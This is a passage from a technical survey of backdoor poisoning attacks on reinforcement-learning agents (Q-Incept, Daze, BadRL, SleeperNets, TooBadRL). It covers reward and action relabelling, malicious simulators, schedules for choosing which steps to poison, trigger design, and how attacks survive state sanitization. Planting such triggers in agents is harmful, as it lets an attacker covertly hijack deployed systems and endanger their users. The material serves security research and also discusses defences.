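The proof leaves out the min and the max, supposedly without loss of generality. The bonus and penalty then always add up to (U − L)/γ, which makes the target action a⁺ strictly better, but the min and max can remove this advantage. In most Atari games, nearly all rewards are 0. If the previous reward is 0, there is no room for a bonus, and if the current reward is also 0, there is no room for a penalty. The target action then only ties with the best ordinary action. The theorem therefore establishes that a⁺ is always among the best actions, but an optimal agent could still ignore the trigger.

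According to Theorem 2, a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the clean task. Inception can only raise a policy's value, because it replaces the target action's consequences with better ones. It doesn't raise the value of an optimal policy, which already picks the best action. So if a policy is optimal in the poisoned task, no other policy can beat it in the clean task, because that other policy would then beat it in the poisoned task too.

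The lemma behind this argument is too broad. A policy that plays well normally but picks a terrible non-target action under the trigger has a lower value in the poisoned task than in the clean one, and is a counterexample to the "if" half of the theorem. The attacker needs only the other half, which still holds, so an agent that masters the poisoned task has also mastered the clean one.

### Q-Incept

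A real attacker doesn't know which action is best and can't change what happened in a finished episode. Q-Incept, the practical attack, trains its own DQN on the victim's clean steps to estimate action values. It then picks which recorded steps to alter, favouring those whose estimated values are furthest above or below the average.

The attack adds the trigger to all of the chosen steps and relabels the action in the above-average ones as the target action. Steps that now show the target action get the highest reward the attacker has seen so far, and the rest get the lowest. The agent therefore sees good outcomes when the trigger appears with the target action and bad outcomes when it appears with any other action.

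In the three-step episode with rewards of 1, 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, suppose the attacker relabels the middle step and raises its reward from 0 to 1. The attacker then lowers the first reward by 0.9, to 0.1, so the first step's return is still 1.81. If the first reward had been 0, the same correction would have made it −0.9, which is outside the allowed range. Without the correction, the first step's return would have risen from 0.81 to 1.71. Q-Incept leaves this error in place. It always uses the extreme rewards instead of the smaller ones in the formal version, because Rathbun and colleagues found that this raised attack success without noticeably hurting clean return.

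### Results on seven tasks

The experiments compared Q-Incept with SleeperNets and TrojDRL on PPO agents, limiting all three attacks to the range of rewards seen so far. In CAGE-2, one of the tasks, the agent defends a simulated computer network, and the target action is to do nothing. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate at the higher and then the lower poisoning rate, averaged over five training runs.

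| Task | Poisoning rates | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% / 0.1% | 100% / 100% | 55.6% / 20.0% | 22.5% / 15.4% |
| Frogger | 0.3% / 0.1% | 100% / 89.5% | 0% / 45.9% | 4.4% / 44.0% |
| Pacman | 0.3% / 0.1% | 100% / 60.1% | 11.3% / 42.7% | 13.5% / 48.9% |
| Breakout | 0.1% / 0.05% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99.3% / 99.1% |
| Robot car | 0.1% / 0.05% | 100% / 100% | 87.0% / 84.0% | 54.0% / 53.4% |
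| CAGE-2 | 1% / 0.5% | 93.2% / 30.6% | 0.1% / 0% | 5.6% / 0% |
| Highway merging | 10% / 7.5% | 61.6% / 53.0% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 1.2% / 3.3% |

The limit on rewards greatly weakens the older attacks. In 2024, when SleeperNets could set rewards without a limit, it reached 100% on Q*bert with a tenth of the higher poisoning rate. The exception is Breakout, where the target action is to stand still. The player can often do that for several steps without losing anything, so a reward within the range is enough.

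In Frogger, the target action is to move down, which can kill the frog if done at the wrong moment. SleeperNets and TrojDRL both did much worse in this game when they altered more steps. This would be expected if each additional step gives the agent more evidence that the target action is harmful.

In an experiment on CAGE-2, removing the relabelling from Q-Incept while keeping the same choice of steps and the same false rewards reduced its success rate from 93% to below 5%. Relabelling is therefore essential to the attack, at least on that task.

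Highway merging was the hardest task for the attacker, even when one training step in ten was altered. Rathbun and colleagues offer three reasons: all rewards are positive, so the attacker can't penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger; agents learn the task very quickly; and a crash ends the episode. The speed of learning matters more than the lack of penalties, which can't be the main reason because Q*bert has no negative rewards either. Training on highway merging lasts only 100,000 steps, compared with 15 million for Q*bert, so the attacker's own network has little time to learn which actions are good. When the researchers gave the attacker a network that had already finished learning, the success rate rose to 93.4%. To do this, an attacker would need unrestricted access to the task beforehand.

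Q-Incept also worked against DQN on Q*bert, with 92.6% success at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. However, steps altered early in training may become less effective later, so the attacker had to interfere with the learning code continually, altering steps each time DQN drew them from its replay memory.

### Daze

Q-Incept still has to rewrite the victim's stored experience. Daze, an attack from February 2026, needs only a malicious simulator of the kind described earlier, whose developer cannot see or change rewards.

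The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the state it returns. What happens next depends on the agent's action:

- If the agent takes the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the clean state and lets the agent choose again, as if the trigger had never appeared.
- If the agent does anything else, it loses control for a few steps while the simulator carries out random actions. The agent is then in what *Beware Untrusted Simulators* calls a dazed state, which has its own visible mark.

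Random actions perform poorly in almost any task, so the victim's own reward function penalizes the agent for ignoring the trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know the task.

Daze solves the Start and Prosper example without changing any rewards. If the agent takes a⁺ when the trigger is present, it can choose again and still go to Prosper, which is worth 99 (or about 98 in the practical version, where the extra step delays getting there). If it takes the other action, the simulator picks an action at random, which ends the episode half of the time, so ignoring the trigger is worth only 49.5.

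Any policy that is optimal in the poisoned task is guaranteed to take the target action in every triggered state and to be optimal in the clean task. This guarantee assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. The Prosper state violates this assumption because all actions there are equally good, so an agent that saw the trigger after reaching Prosper would lose nothing by ignoring it. Most practical tasks have few such states, and a few random actions will usually move the agent to a state where its choices matter.

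Daze is consistent with the theorem of Rangi and colleagues that an attacker can't always succeed by changing only actions. Their theorem covers attackers who interfere only when the learner departs from the target policy. Daze also interferes when the agent chooses the target action, by not carrying it out. Like inception, it hides the action's consequences from the agent during training.

An earlier trojan attack than Daze also left rewards alone, though *Beware Untrusted Simulators* presents Daze as the first to do so. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) let an attacker append extra numbers to the victim's observations without changing rewards or transitions. The attacker could later use those numbers to steer the trained agent, for example by making a robot arm reach for the wrong circle. But the attacker has to practise by training huge numbers of victims from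 scratch, more than eight million for a simple pole-balancing task. The attack also relies on how neural networks generalise, and Lu and colleagues prove that it has no effect on a learner that stores a separate entry for each state. Daze should work on such a learner too, because it changes which action is best.

### How well Daze works

The table compares Daze with Q-Incept on four Atari games. Each cell gives the attack success rate and the average clean score. The poisoning rate was 0.3% for both attacks on every game except Breakout, where Q-Incept's was 0.1%.

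| Game | Daze | Q-Incept | Unpoisoned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 99.3% / 18,052 | 100% / 18,381 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9% / 479.8 | 100% / 392.3 | 380.4 |
| Pacman | 99.4% / 591.8 | 100% / 583.0 | 628.7 |
| Breakout | 97.6% / 465.6 | 100% / 460.8 | 476.5 |

The Q-Incept figures here come from the 2025 paper. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* prints a comparison less favourable to Q-Incept, pairing a Pacman score of 457.1 with a success rate of 100%. That score and its standard deviation match the 2025 run at the lower poisoning rate, where the attack succeeded only 60.1% of the time. The other three Q-Incept scores also match lower-rate runs. When each score is paired with the success rate from the same run, Daze clearly leads in clean score only on Frogger, so the results don't support the claim that it greatly outperforms earlier attacks on this measure.

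On three MuJoCo tasks at a poisoning rate of 1%, Daze brought the agent's action close to the target between 92% and 99% of the time, with no clear loss of clean return. Adapted versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets did so 20% to 66% and 0% to 8% of the time, respectively, but both were designed for discrete actions and might do better with a more careful adaptation. The poisoning rate also excludes the dazed steps, which made up another 2% of training on one task, so Daze tampered with about three times as many steps there as the other attacks.

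The learning algorithm made some difference. Against DQN at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Daze succeeded 96.5% of the time on Q*bert but only 74.1% on Breakout.

The attack also transferred to real robots. When a foam cross hung in view, a TurtleBot drove into another robot, and a Fetch robot turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. These demonstrations had no measured success rate and may not have been the first of their kind, since *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (January 2026) describes an attack on a real TurtleBot3.

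### What a defender can still check

A range check finds nothing wrong with either attack, so the defender needs a part of the training process that the attacker can't reach.

Q-Incept's rewards are possible for the task but often wrong for the step. In Breakout, for example, it may record a reward of 1 when the score didn't change. A victim who recalculates rewards from the game's own score would notice. In most tasks, Q-Incept also changes the recorded action in about half of the steps it alters. Comparing the recorded actions with a separate log of the actions the environment received would reveal these changes, unless the intruder can edit that log too.

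PPO allows a further check because it stores the probability of each action when the agent takes it. Recalculating these probabilities just before the next update should give the same numbers. If an attacker had added a trigger to a step and changed its action label, the recalculated probability would usually differ from the stored one, unless the attacker had corrected the stored value too. Training is also slower under Q-Incept, which ran at 730 steps per second on Q*bert, compared with 1,038 for SleeperNets. No published work has tested these checks against Q-Incept, so how well they work in practice is unknown.

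These checks would all miss Daze, because its rewards are genuine and the log would show the actions the agent really chose. The evidence is in the transitions, where the next state sometimes doesn't follow from the action. A victim who has a second simulator they trust could check for this by replaying some of the recorded actions in it. Such mismatches are hard to spot in robotics training, because developers often randomise observations and actions so that the policy will cope with the real world. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* recommends simulators whose code the victim can read, but acknowledges that someone reading the code may still miss the attack.

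A defence can also remove the trigger after training. State sanitization uses clean observations to learn how the input normally varies, then filters out everything else. On Q*bert, it cut Q-Incept's success rate to 18%. Rathbun and colleagues then ran the same filter and trained the agent to respond to whatever remained of the trigger. After that, no setting of the filter stopped the attack without ruining the agent's play. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* cites this result as also breaking a second defence, BIRD, but the experiment covered only state sanitization.

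Both defences need clean data, which a malicious simulator won't provide. A victim with a physical robot could collect some from the robot's sensors, but real images are noisier than simulated ones, and the filter might misclassify that noise as a trigger.

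## Which timesteps to poison, and how many

An attacker who has settled on the false rewards still has to choose which steps to alter. The poisoning rate β is the share of training timesteps that the attacker alters, but papers use the term for three different quantities:

- the budget, which is the largest share the attacker may alter
- the realised rate, which is lower than the budget if the attacker stops early or finds few suitable steps
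- the count, which is the realised rate multiplied by the length of training

Kiourti and colleagues set their poisoning budget as a number of states. They usually alter 20,000 of 80 million states, or 0.025%; altering a million would be 1.25%. Rathbun and colleagues instead set theirs as a share of each episode's timesteps.

An attack with a higher poisoning rate can still alter fewer timesteps, because training runs differ in length. The SleeperNets budget was 0.5% of timesteps on highway merging, about 17 times the 0.03% on Q*bert. If those runs were as long as the ones in the 2025 paper on Q-Incept, which lasted 100,000 steps on highway merging and 15 million on Q*bert, the budgets come to 500 and 4,500 altered steps respectively.

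For a victim who inspects a random sample of timesteps, the percentage of steps altered matters more than the total number. A sample of 1,000 steps has a 22% chance of including at least one altered step if the rate is 0.025%, and an almost 100% chance if the rate is 1.25%, however long training lasts. How well the agent learns the trojan probably depends more on the total number of altered steps, because each one is an example to learn from.

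The SleeperNets pseudocode multiplies the poisoning rate β by the episode's length and rounds down, so at 0.5% any episode shorter than 200 steps would contain no poisoned steps. Highway episodes are probably much shorter than that, yet the attack worked there, so the actual code presumably handles rounding differently.

### The same 20,000 steps at different times

Kiourti and colleagues tested several poisoning schedules on Breakout:

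- altering the first 20,000 states of training: no working trojan
- altering 20,000 states in the middle: no working trojan
- altering the last 20,000 states: no working trojan
- altering 20,000 states at regular intervals, or one in 4,000: a working trojan
- altering 1 million states: the agent fails to learn the game

They conclude that timing is central to the poisoning's success. Their evidence comes from one game, apparently with one run per schedule, and they don't test why the blocks failed. The explanations below are therefore conjecture, although other papers are relevant to some of them.

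Forgetting is a likely explanation for the failures of the first two blocks. After the first block, the agent trains on almost 80 million clean states, none of which help maintain its response to the trigger. Cui and colleagues also think hand-made triggers need heavy poisoning because of forgetting, but they don't measure forgetting directly. Forgetting can't explain why the last block fails, because no training follows that block.

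The last block may leave too little time for the policy to learn the trojan. Suppose the network updates once every 80 steps, as it would with 16 parallel games of five steps each. A block of 20,000 altered states then affects 250 updates, while the evenly spaced schedule affects 20,000. Learning rates also often shrink towards the end of training, which would weaken a late block further.

Late poisoning can also work under other conditions. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, the attacker first trains a clean navigation policy and then fine-tunes it for 200 rounds of 2,048 steps. Altering 5% of each round gives about 20,400 altered steps, almost the same number as in the failed Breakout block. The robot then carried out the target behaviour in 83.5% of trials. But this attack pushes the network's output directly towards the target action instead of relying on rewards, so each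 altered step probably has more effect. The attacker must also control the training update, although the stated threat model only allows adding triggers to training data.

Forgetting fits the result from the first Breakout block better than another possible explanation, that an untrained policy is too unstable to learn a trojan. In *TooBadRL*, poisoning from the start on Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, made the attack succeed quickly but kept the agent's clean return near zero throughout training. An untrained policy can evidently learn the response to a trigger. Forgetting could also explain why the two results differ, because the Hopper poisoning continued after the early steps and the Breakout poisoning stopped.

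The blocks are also denser than the even schedule. If every state in a block contains the trigger, the agent sees no clean states during those updates, so it may learn to favour the target action with or without the trigger, then unlearn this once clean training resumes. To separate the effects of density and timing, an experiment would have to mix altered and clean steps within one short stretch of training.

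### BadRL waits for a costly moment

TrojDRL's regular schedule takes no account of what is happening in the game. BadRL instead looks for states in which the target action a⁺ would do the most harm. Cui and colleagues define the attack value of a state as

V_A(s) = Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a⁺)

where π* is the best policy for the clean task and Q* gives its action values. The attack value is therefore the return that the agent loses by taking the target action once and playing perfectly afterwards. In Breakout, it is low while the ball is far away and high when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

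Before the attack, the attacker estimates Q* by playing the clean task in a simulator for as long as necessary. During the victim's training, the attacker does the following at each step:

1. Check whether a good policy would now take a particular action, such as moving right.
2. If so, calculate the state's attack value and add it to a running list.
3. Alter the step if its value is in the top k% of the list and the share of steps altered so far is below the budget.

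The last check prevents the attacker from using up the budget early. With a budget of 0.003%, it allows about one altered step for every 33,333 steps played so far. As long as suitable states are common, BadRL therefore spreads its poisoning over training much as TrojDRL does. The attack value only determines which step to poison within each stretch.

Cui and colleagues give 0.003% as their headline poisoning rate. They compared BadRL with TrojDRL on four Atari games at the same rates, using five random seeds and 30 test episodes per seed. Each cell below shows, in order, the attack success rate, the share of the normal score that the agent keeps without the trigger, and the share it loses when the attacker uses the trigger.

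| Game | Poisoning rate | BadRL | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 99.4% / 98.7% / 87.8% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% / 100% / 84.9% | 26.8% / 94.9% / 3.1% |
| Q*bert | 0.002% | 100% / 93.9% / 75.9% | 35.3% / 78.0% / 5.4% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% / 99.2% / 76.1% | 15.9% / 95.5% / 32.6% |

BadRL also uses attack values to time the trigger after training. It needed the trigger in only 0.5% to 4.9% of test states, so an attacker who can choose when to show it at deployment can do a lot of damage with few triggers.

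The number of altered timesteps is harder to determine. Cui and colleagues report full success on Breakout after 30,000 "training steps", but the budget rule would have allowed only one altered timestep by then. Their "training steps" are almost certainly larger units, such as network updates. If training lasted 80 million timesteps, as in TrojDRL, 0.003% would be 2,400 altered timesteps.

### How much the choice of moment adds

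Cui and colleagues' Breakout ablation suggests that BadRL's effectiveness does not come largely from its choice of timesteps, although they attribute it to that choice. All three versions below choose timesteps in the same way. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of the normal score kept without the trigger.

| Version | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BadRL | 100% / 100% | 100% / 96.8% | 100% / 23.6% |
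| BadRL-W, no control over actions | 87.6% / 99.3% | 81.6% / 95.7% | 100% / 52.5% |
| BadRL-M, hand-made trigger | 4.0% / 98.0% | 93.3% / 83.8% | 100% / 0.2% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, replacing BadRL's optimised trigger with a hand-made one cuts attack success from 100% to 4%. TrojDRL's success rate was 27% at the same poisoning rate, with regularly spaced timesteps and a plain trigger. The triggers and test procedures differed, so this doesn't prove that BadRL's choice of timesteps made the attack less effective, but that choice clearly wasn't enough on its own.

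BadRL's fixed rewards may be part of the reason. Rewards of +η and −η can outweigh a loss of future return only if that loss is below 2η. BadRL selects the states with the highest attack values, where the loss is usually largest and a fixed reward is therefore most likely to fail.

Results from Rathbun and colleagues fit this explanation. With rewards of ±1, BadRL-M succeeded 41% of the time on Breakout and 15% on Q*bert, well below TrojDRL's rates. Rewards of ±5 raised its success rate in both games.

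Cui and colleagues' feasibility theorem proves only that a policy exists which takes the target action under the trigger and otherwise plays optimally. The proof swaps the consequences of the best action and the target action in the targeted states. BadRL does not make this swap, so the theorem does not guarantee that BadRL's fixed rewards will produce such a policy.

The attack also needs more access than TrojDRL. Cui and colleagues suggest that someone attacking a self-driving system could use their own vehicles to collect driving data in similar areas. Rathbun and colleagues object that free access to the task is unlikely when the victim trains in a proprietary environment. Cui and colleagues also describe the attack as black-box, which seems inconsistent with using the victim network's gradients to optimise the trigger.

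Selectivity can also leave much of the budget unused. On highway merging, few states had a high attack value, so BadRL-M's actual poisoning rate fell far below its 0.5% budget. Rathbun and colleagues attribute the attack's 0.2% success rate to this.

### SleeperNets at six budgets

SleeperNets poisons randomly chosen timesteps. Rathbun and colleagues varied the poisoning budget on highway merging with c = 40 and without cancelling future return (α = 0). Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the benign return ratio.

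| Budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% / 99.9% | 4.7% / 98.9% | 0.2% / 100% |
| 0.25% | 95.1% / 98.8% | 5.0% / 97.1% | 0.3% / 100% |
| 0.5% | 100% / 99.1% | 57.2% / 88.7% | 0.2% / 100% |
| 1% | 100% / 96.5% | 73.0% / 82.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| 2.5% | 100% / 98.0% | 92.1% / 89.1% | 10.9% / 99.4% |
| 5% | 99.9% / 77.4% | 83.9% / 64.8% | 37.4% / 93.7% |

The paper's printed table appears to swap the labels of the last two attacks. The labels above follow its prose and other results, which give TrojDRL-W 57.2% at a budget of 0.5%.

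SleeperNets' success rate rises from almost zero to 95% between budgets of 0.1% and 0.25%, so an attack with a slightly too small budget will almost always fail. Raising the budget to 5% reduces the average clean return by almost a quarter, but the standard deviation is 36 percentage points over three runs, so a single bad run may account for most of the loss. The results show no sign of a common upper limit on the budget across tasks. SleeperNets kept 98% of its clean return at 2.5% here, while half that rate ruined TrojDRL's Breakout agent.

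### Stopping once the trojan works

In their main experiments, Rathbun and colleagues let all three attacks skip poisoning whenever the current attack success rate was 100%, which they call annealing. For SleeperNets, this reduced the poisoning rate to 0.001% on Breakout, a thirtieth of the budget, and to 0.0006% on Bitcoin trading, about an eighth of the budget.

Annealing requires the attacker to keep testing the victim's current policy on triggered observations. An intruder on the training machine could do this, but a simulator developer would see only the actions the agent takes when the trigger appears. Testing also helps the attacker counter forgetting by resuming poisoning as soon as the attack's success drops.

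Rathbun and colleagues say their results come from "extremely low poisoning rates (less than 0.05%)". The budgets for the Atari games and Bitcoin trading fit that description, but those for car racing, the robot car and highway merging were 0.5%, ten times that figure. Annealing may have lowered the actual rates for car racing and the robot car, but highway merging was the only task where it didn't bring SleeperNets' rate well below those of the other attacks. SleeperNets also failed on highway merging in the budget test at 0.1%, twice the quoted figure.

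### Choosing steps by watching the agent

Kiourti and colleagues called their schedules open-loop because they were fixed in advance. They left closed-loop attacks, which respond to the agent's progress, to future work. Annealing is one simple closed-loop method. Q-Incept is another, since it favours steps with unusually high or low estimated values.

*TooBadRL* delays poisoning until the agent's clean performance levels off. The attacker measures this performance at regular intervals and uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the latest k scores with the k before them. Poisoning starts once the difference is not significant, usually at the 5% level. The delay is meant to let the agent learn the clean task first and avoid the damage seen on Hopper.

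This rule can start the attack too early in two cases. With k = 5, a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so the attacker would start at the first check even if every score had improved. Scores are also flat before an agent begins to learn, and the test can't separate that case from a policy that has finished learning.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* reports the most direct test of selecting individual steps. After each round of training, the attacker ranks the steps by the absolute value of their advantage and alters the top 5%. Choosing steps at random instead reduced attack success on the real robot from 83.5% to 51.6% and raised its clean success rate from 89.1% to 90.2%. The justification for the ranking is that steps with large advantages influence the policy more. This holds for ordinary PPO updates, but the attack's own update doesn't use the advantage, so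 the higher attack success needs another explanation. Perhaps large advantages tend to occur near obstacles, where the robot later meets the trigger.

Larger budgets brought diminishing returns in the same experiment. Attack success rose to 88.7% at a 10% budget and 89.4% at 15%, while clean success fell to 87.3% and then 81.6%. These budgets are percentages of fine-tuning steps only, so the share of all training steps would be lower.

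*CS-GBA* (2026) applies a similar idea to offline learning. It alters the 5% of stored steps with the largest temporal-difference error, which is the gap between a value estimate and the reward plus the next estimate. BAFFLE, a competing attack, alters a random 10%. The two attacks also use different triggers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of how the steps are chosen.

Liu and colleagues instead trained a second agent to decide when their malicious opponent should show the trigger, rewarding it when the victim responded as intended and penalizing it for each use. The victim generally responded more than 80% of the time during training, but much less often in later tests. The second agent had learned to pick moments when the victim would have made the desired moves anyway, because they didn't lower its reward. The victim therefore never had to learn to obey the trigger when doing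 so did lower its reward. BadRL has the opposite problem, since it trains on the moments when the target action lowers the victim's reward the most. Liu and colleagues leave an efficient timing strategy to future work.

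## Triggers in images and in low-dimensional states

The agent can only learn a trojan if triggered observations look different from ordinary ones. The masking formula that TrojDRL uses can describe any trigger that overwrites part of an observation:

s̃ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

The mask m marks which numbers to change, and Δ holds the new values. Take an image of nine pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and set Δ to 0.5 everywhere:

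| Original image s | Mask m | Triggered image s̃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.0 |
| 0.0, 0.9, 0.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0, 0.9, 0.0 |
| 0.0, 0.0, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.6 |

The top left pixel becomes (1 − 1) × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while the centre pixel stays at (1 − 0) × 0.9 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the background were already 0.5, the trigger would change nothing. If the ball were at the centre pixel and the mask covered it, the trigger would hide the ball from the agent. A mask value between 0 and 1 blends the two images. With m = 0.2, the centre pixel would become 0.82, which a person might miss.

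The formula describes a single observation. Some attacks spread the trigger over several timesteps, which takes a sequence of masks.

### Pixel triggers

Kiourti and colleagues put their grey patch on only the latest of the four frames, while Rathbun and colleagues put a 6 × 6 checkerboard at the top of all four. Unlike a grey patch, a checkerboard can't disappear into a background of one colour.

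The choice of frames matters if the trigger is a real object in front of a camera. The object would appear in one frame at first and in all four after three more steps. During training, an agent trained with TrojDRL's patch would have seen the trigger only in a single frame, and an agent trained with the checkerboard would have seen it only in all four.

Kiourti and colleagues also report, though only in a graph caption, that smaller patches need more poisoning. This would be expected if the network's first layer just added up weighted pixels. A gradient step would change the weight of each patch pixel in proportion to its brightness, so the patch's total effect would grow with the number of pixels. A 36-pixel patch would then gain influence four times as fast as a nine-pixel patch of the same shade, or 16 times as fast if it were in all four frames and the smaller patch in only one. Real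 networks are more complicated, and Rathbun and colleagues did not compare different triggers, so the advantage of their larger pattern is unknown.

### States without an idle corner

A game screen usually has a corner where nothing important happens. A patch there should not change how a normal agent plays, as the control condition requires. Control tasks are harder for the attacker because the whole state may be a dozen numbers or fewer, all of which the agent needs.

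In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. One of Ma and colleagues' triggers sets the position to −4.8. The state (0.1, 0.3, −0.02, 0.4) then becomes (−4.8, 0.3, −0.02, 0.4). Episodes end when the cart is more than 2.4 from the centre, so this reading can't occur in normal play.

However, a false reading can make the target action reasonable. Another of their CartPole triggers sets the pole's angle to −0.42, leaning far to the left, and the target action is to push the cart left, which is how one catches a pole falling that way. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, one trigger sets the car's velocity to top speed to the right, and the target action is to accelerate to the right. A well-trained agent would probably do this anyway. A high success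 rate on either task is weak evidence that the attack worked unless a normal policy, shown the same reading, does something else.

*Angel or Demon* (2026) explains triggers of this kind as tampering with sensors. In Lunar Lander, for example, the attacker makes a force sensor output 0, so that the left leg seems not to have touched the ground. But the sensor already reads 0 during the descent, so the trigger changes the observation only after that leg has landed.

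A value can also be normal by itself but impossible in combination with the others. Acrobot, a task with a two-part pendulum, describes the first joint by the cosine and sine of its angle, whose squares must add up to 1. One of Ma and colleagues' triggers sets the cosine to 1 and leaves the sine unchanged. If the sine is 0.6, the squares add up to 1.36. The impossible combination gives the network a distinctive pattern to learn, but a victim who knows the constraint could test for it with one line of code.

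### Four vases and an extra input

Rathbun and colleagues' trigger for a robot car is an impossible combination of this kind, because it makes four vases appear around the car when the task has only one. The car has 16 lidar readings that show how close a vase is in each direction, and the trigger sets the front, back, left and right readings to 1.

The target action is to accelerate, which is a bad choice with a vase directly ahead, so the false observation doesn't justify it, unlike in the CartPole example. The observation could still affect a normal policy in other ways, since a car that seems surrounded might stop or turn. Rathbun and colleagues do not report how an unpoisoned car responds.

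In the Bitcoin task, the researchers avoided falsifying prices by adding a yes/no input, which in effect gave the state an unused part.

I don't think this is a realistic attack on most trading agents. The extra input changes the size of the network's first layer, so the attacker needs more than the ability to alter observations, and the victim would have to accept an input with no purpose. The input would be 0 in every clean step, so a routine check for constant inputs would find it. The attacker would also need to control the data feed after deployment to set the input to 1. The attack is more plausible if the feed already contains a field that is almost always 0, such as a trading-halt marker.

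The extra input also makes the trojan unusually easy to learn, because no other behaviour depends on that input. This may partly explain why SleeperNets needed to alter only 0.0006% of steps on this task. The result is weak evidence of how many steps an attacker would need to alter with a trigger made of prices and volumes.

### Triggers that belong to the task

All of the triggers above are meant to look foreign to the task. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) instead proposes in-distribution triggers, which are patterns in observations that the environment can produce. In Breakout, such a trigger might be a particular combination of the ball's position, speed and direction. A simple trigger, which later papers call out-of-distribution, is a pattern in observations that the environment cannot produce.

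*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) adds that the conditions for the trigger should be exceedingly rare in normal operation. This is an important difference from Ashcraft and Karra's definition, which doesn't require rarity.

Ashcraft and Karra's attacker controls the environment and treats the trojan as a second task. PPO trains on clean and triggered copies of the environment in parallel, with a different reward function in the triggered copies. They tested the method in three environments and often succeeded when 10% to 20% of the data was triggered, for example with two triggered copies and eight clean ones. This is hundreds of times TrojDRL's poisoning rate, so the method suits an outsourced trainer better than an intruder.

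The experiments in the Atari game **Boxing** used only simple triggers. One agent saw the screen, and its trigger was a grey top left corner. The other read the console's memory, and its trigger multiplied every number by 10 and kept the remainder after division by 255. Triggered copies had the sign of the reward reversed. Both agents scored 52 on average in the clean game, but under the trigger the screen agent scored −60 and the memory agent −66. A random player roughly breaks even in Boxing, so the agents had learned to lose when triggered. The SleeperNets proofs require an invertible trigger, and the memory trigger is not invertible because it maps different numbers, such as 20 and 71, to the same value, 200.

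LavaWorld is a grid where the agent must reach a green square without stepping in lava. A river of lava crosses the grid, and an extra line of three lava squares meets it to form a cross or T shape, which is the trigger. The attacker falsifies only the reward and leaves the observations unchanged. When the agent has the shape in view, it gets a positive reward only for stepping into one of the shape's lava squares. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the shape in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

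Pursuit is a game in which several agents surround a moving target. Ashcraft and Karra trained four normal agents, then fine-tuned one with a new reward that was positive when the agents were one step away from surrounding the target, negative when they surrounded it, and zero otherwise. The agent learned to stop just short of surrounding the target. The trigger is the almost-surrounded position, which the agents pass through before nearly every capture. Ashcraft and Karra give no clean score for the fine-tuned agent, but little of the clean task seems to be left, so I would call this policy replacement rather than a trojan.

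Ashcraft and Karra expect in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect because detection methods tend to look for anomalies, but they did not test this. The 2024 paper found little further work on the subject. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) has since addressed the subject with four environments.

### When triggered and ordinary states overlap

An in-distribution trigger violates the assumption in SleeperNets' theory that triggered states never occur in the clean task. If a state x is both a triggered state and a clean-task state, Lemma 1 implies that its value is the probability of the target action, while Lemma 2 implies that its value is the same as in the clean task. These two results are generally incompatible.

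A short calculation shows what happens instead. Suppose that a share w of x's appearances in training are poisoned. In those, SleeperNets' adaptive rule makes the target action worth 1 and every other action worth 0. In the rest, the target action earns D less than the best action. The agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it learns from the average, and the target action wins only if

w > (1 − w) × D

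The attacker must poison more than half of the appearances of x if D is 1, and more than 90% if D is 9. If the agent does learn to prefer the target action, it also takes that action when x occurs naturally, which lowers its clean return. Rare triggers ease both problems, which is why Rathbun and colleagues expect their attack to tolerate some overlap.

In LavaWorld, the false reward applied whenever the shape was in view, so w was 1 and the agent had no conflicting evidence. The conflict would appear only in clean play. If one normal layout in ten contained the shape, the agent would reach the goal in at most 88% of episodes instead of 97%. The published clean result does not reflect this loss because it covers only episodes without the trigger.

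Some evidence suggests that overlap makes trojans harder to plant. *TooBadRL* includes a baseline called PAIT, which uses in-distribution triggers and is apparently based on Ashcraft and Karra's method. Against PPO, PAIT succeeded 96% of the time on CartPole and 81% on Lunar Lander, but less than 2% on the locomotion tasks Bipedal Walker, Hopper and Half-Cheetah. The paper doesn't investigate the cause.

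### Optimising the trigger

TooBadRL searches for a trigger instead of using a handmade one. The previous section covered its rule for when to start poisoning. Its other two parts determine which number in the state to change and what value to give it.

To choose the number, the attacker estimates how much each one influences the policy with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. Suppose a state has two numbers, and the probability of some action is:

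- 0.2 if both numbers are at their averages
- 0.5 if only the first has its real value
- 0.3 if only the second has its real value
- 0.9 if both have their real values

The first number raises the result by 0.3 if it is added first (0.5 − 0.2) and by 0.6 if it is added second (0.9 − 0.3), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The second number's is 0.25. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.7. A state of 24 numbers has almost 17 million combinations, so TooBadRL estimates the values from a sample. It then averages their sizes over many states and picks the number with the most influence.

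To set the value, the attacker takes a typical state and puts the chosen number at the middle of its allowed range. The attacker then uses the policy network's gradient to adjust the number in small steps within that range, making the policy more likely to take the target action. For continuous actions, the attacker instead minimises the distance to the target action.

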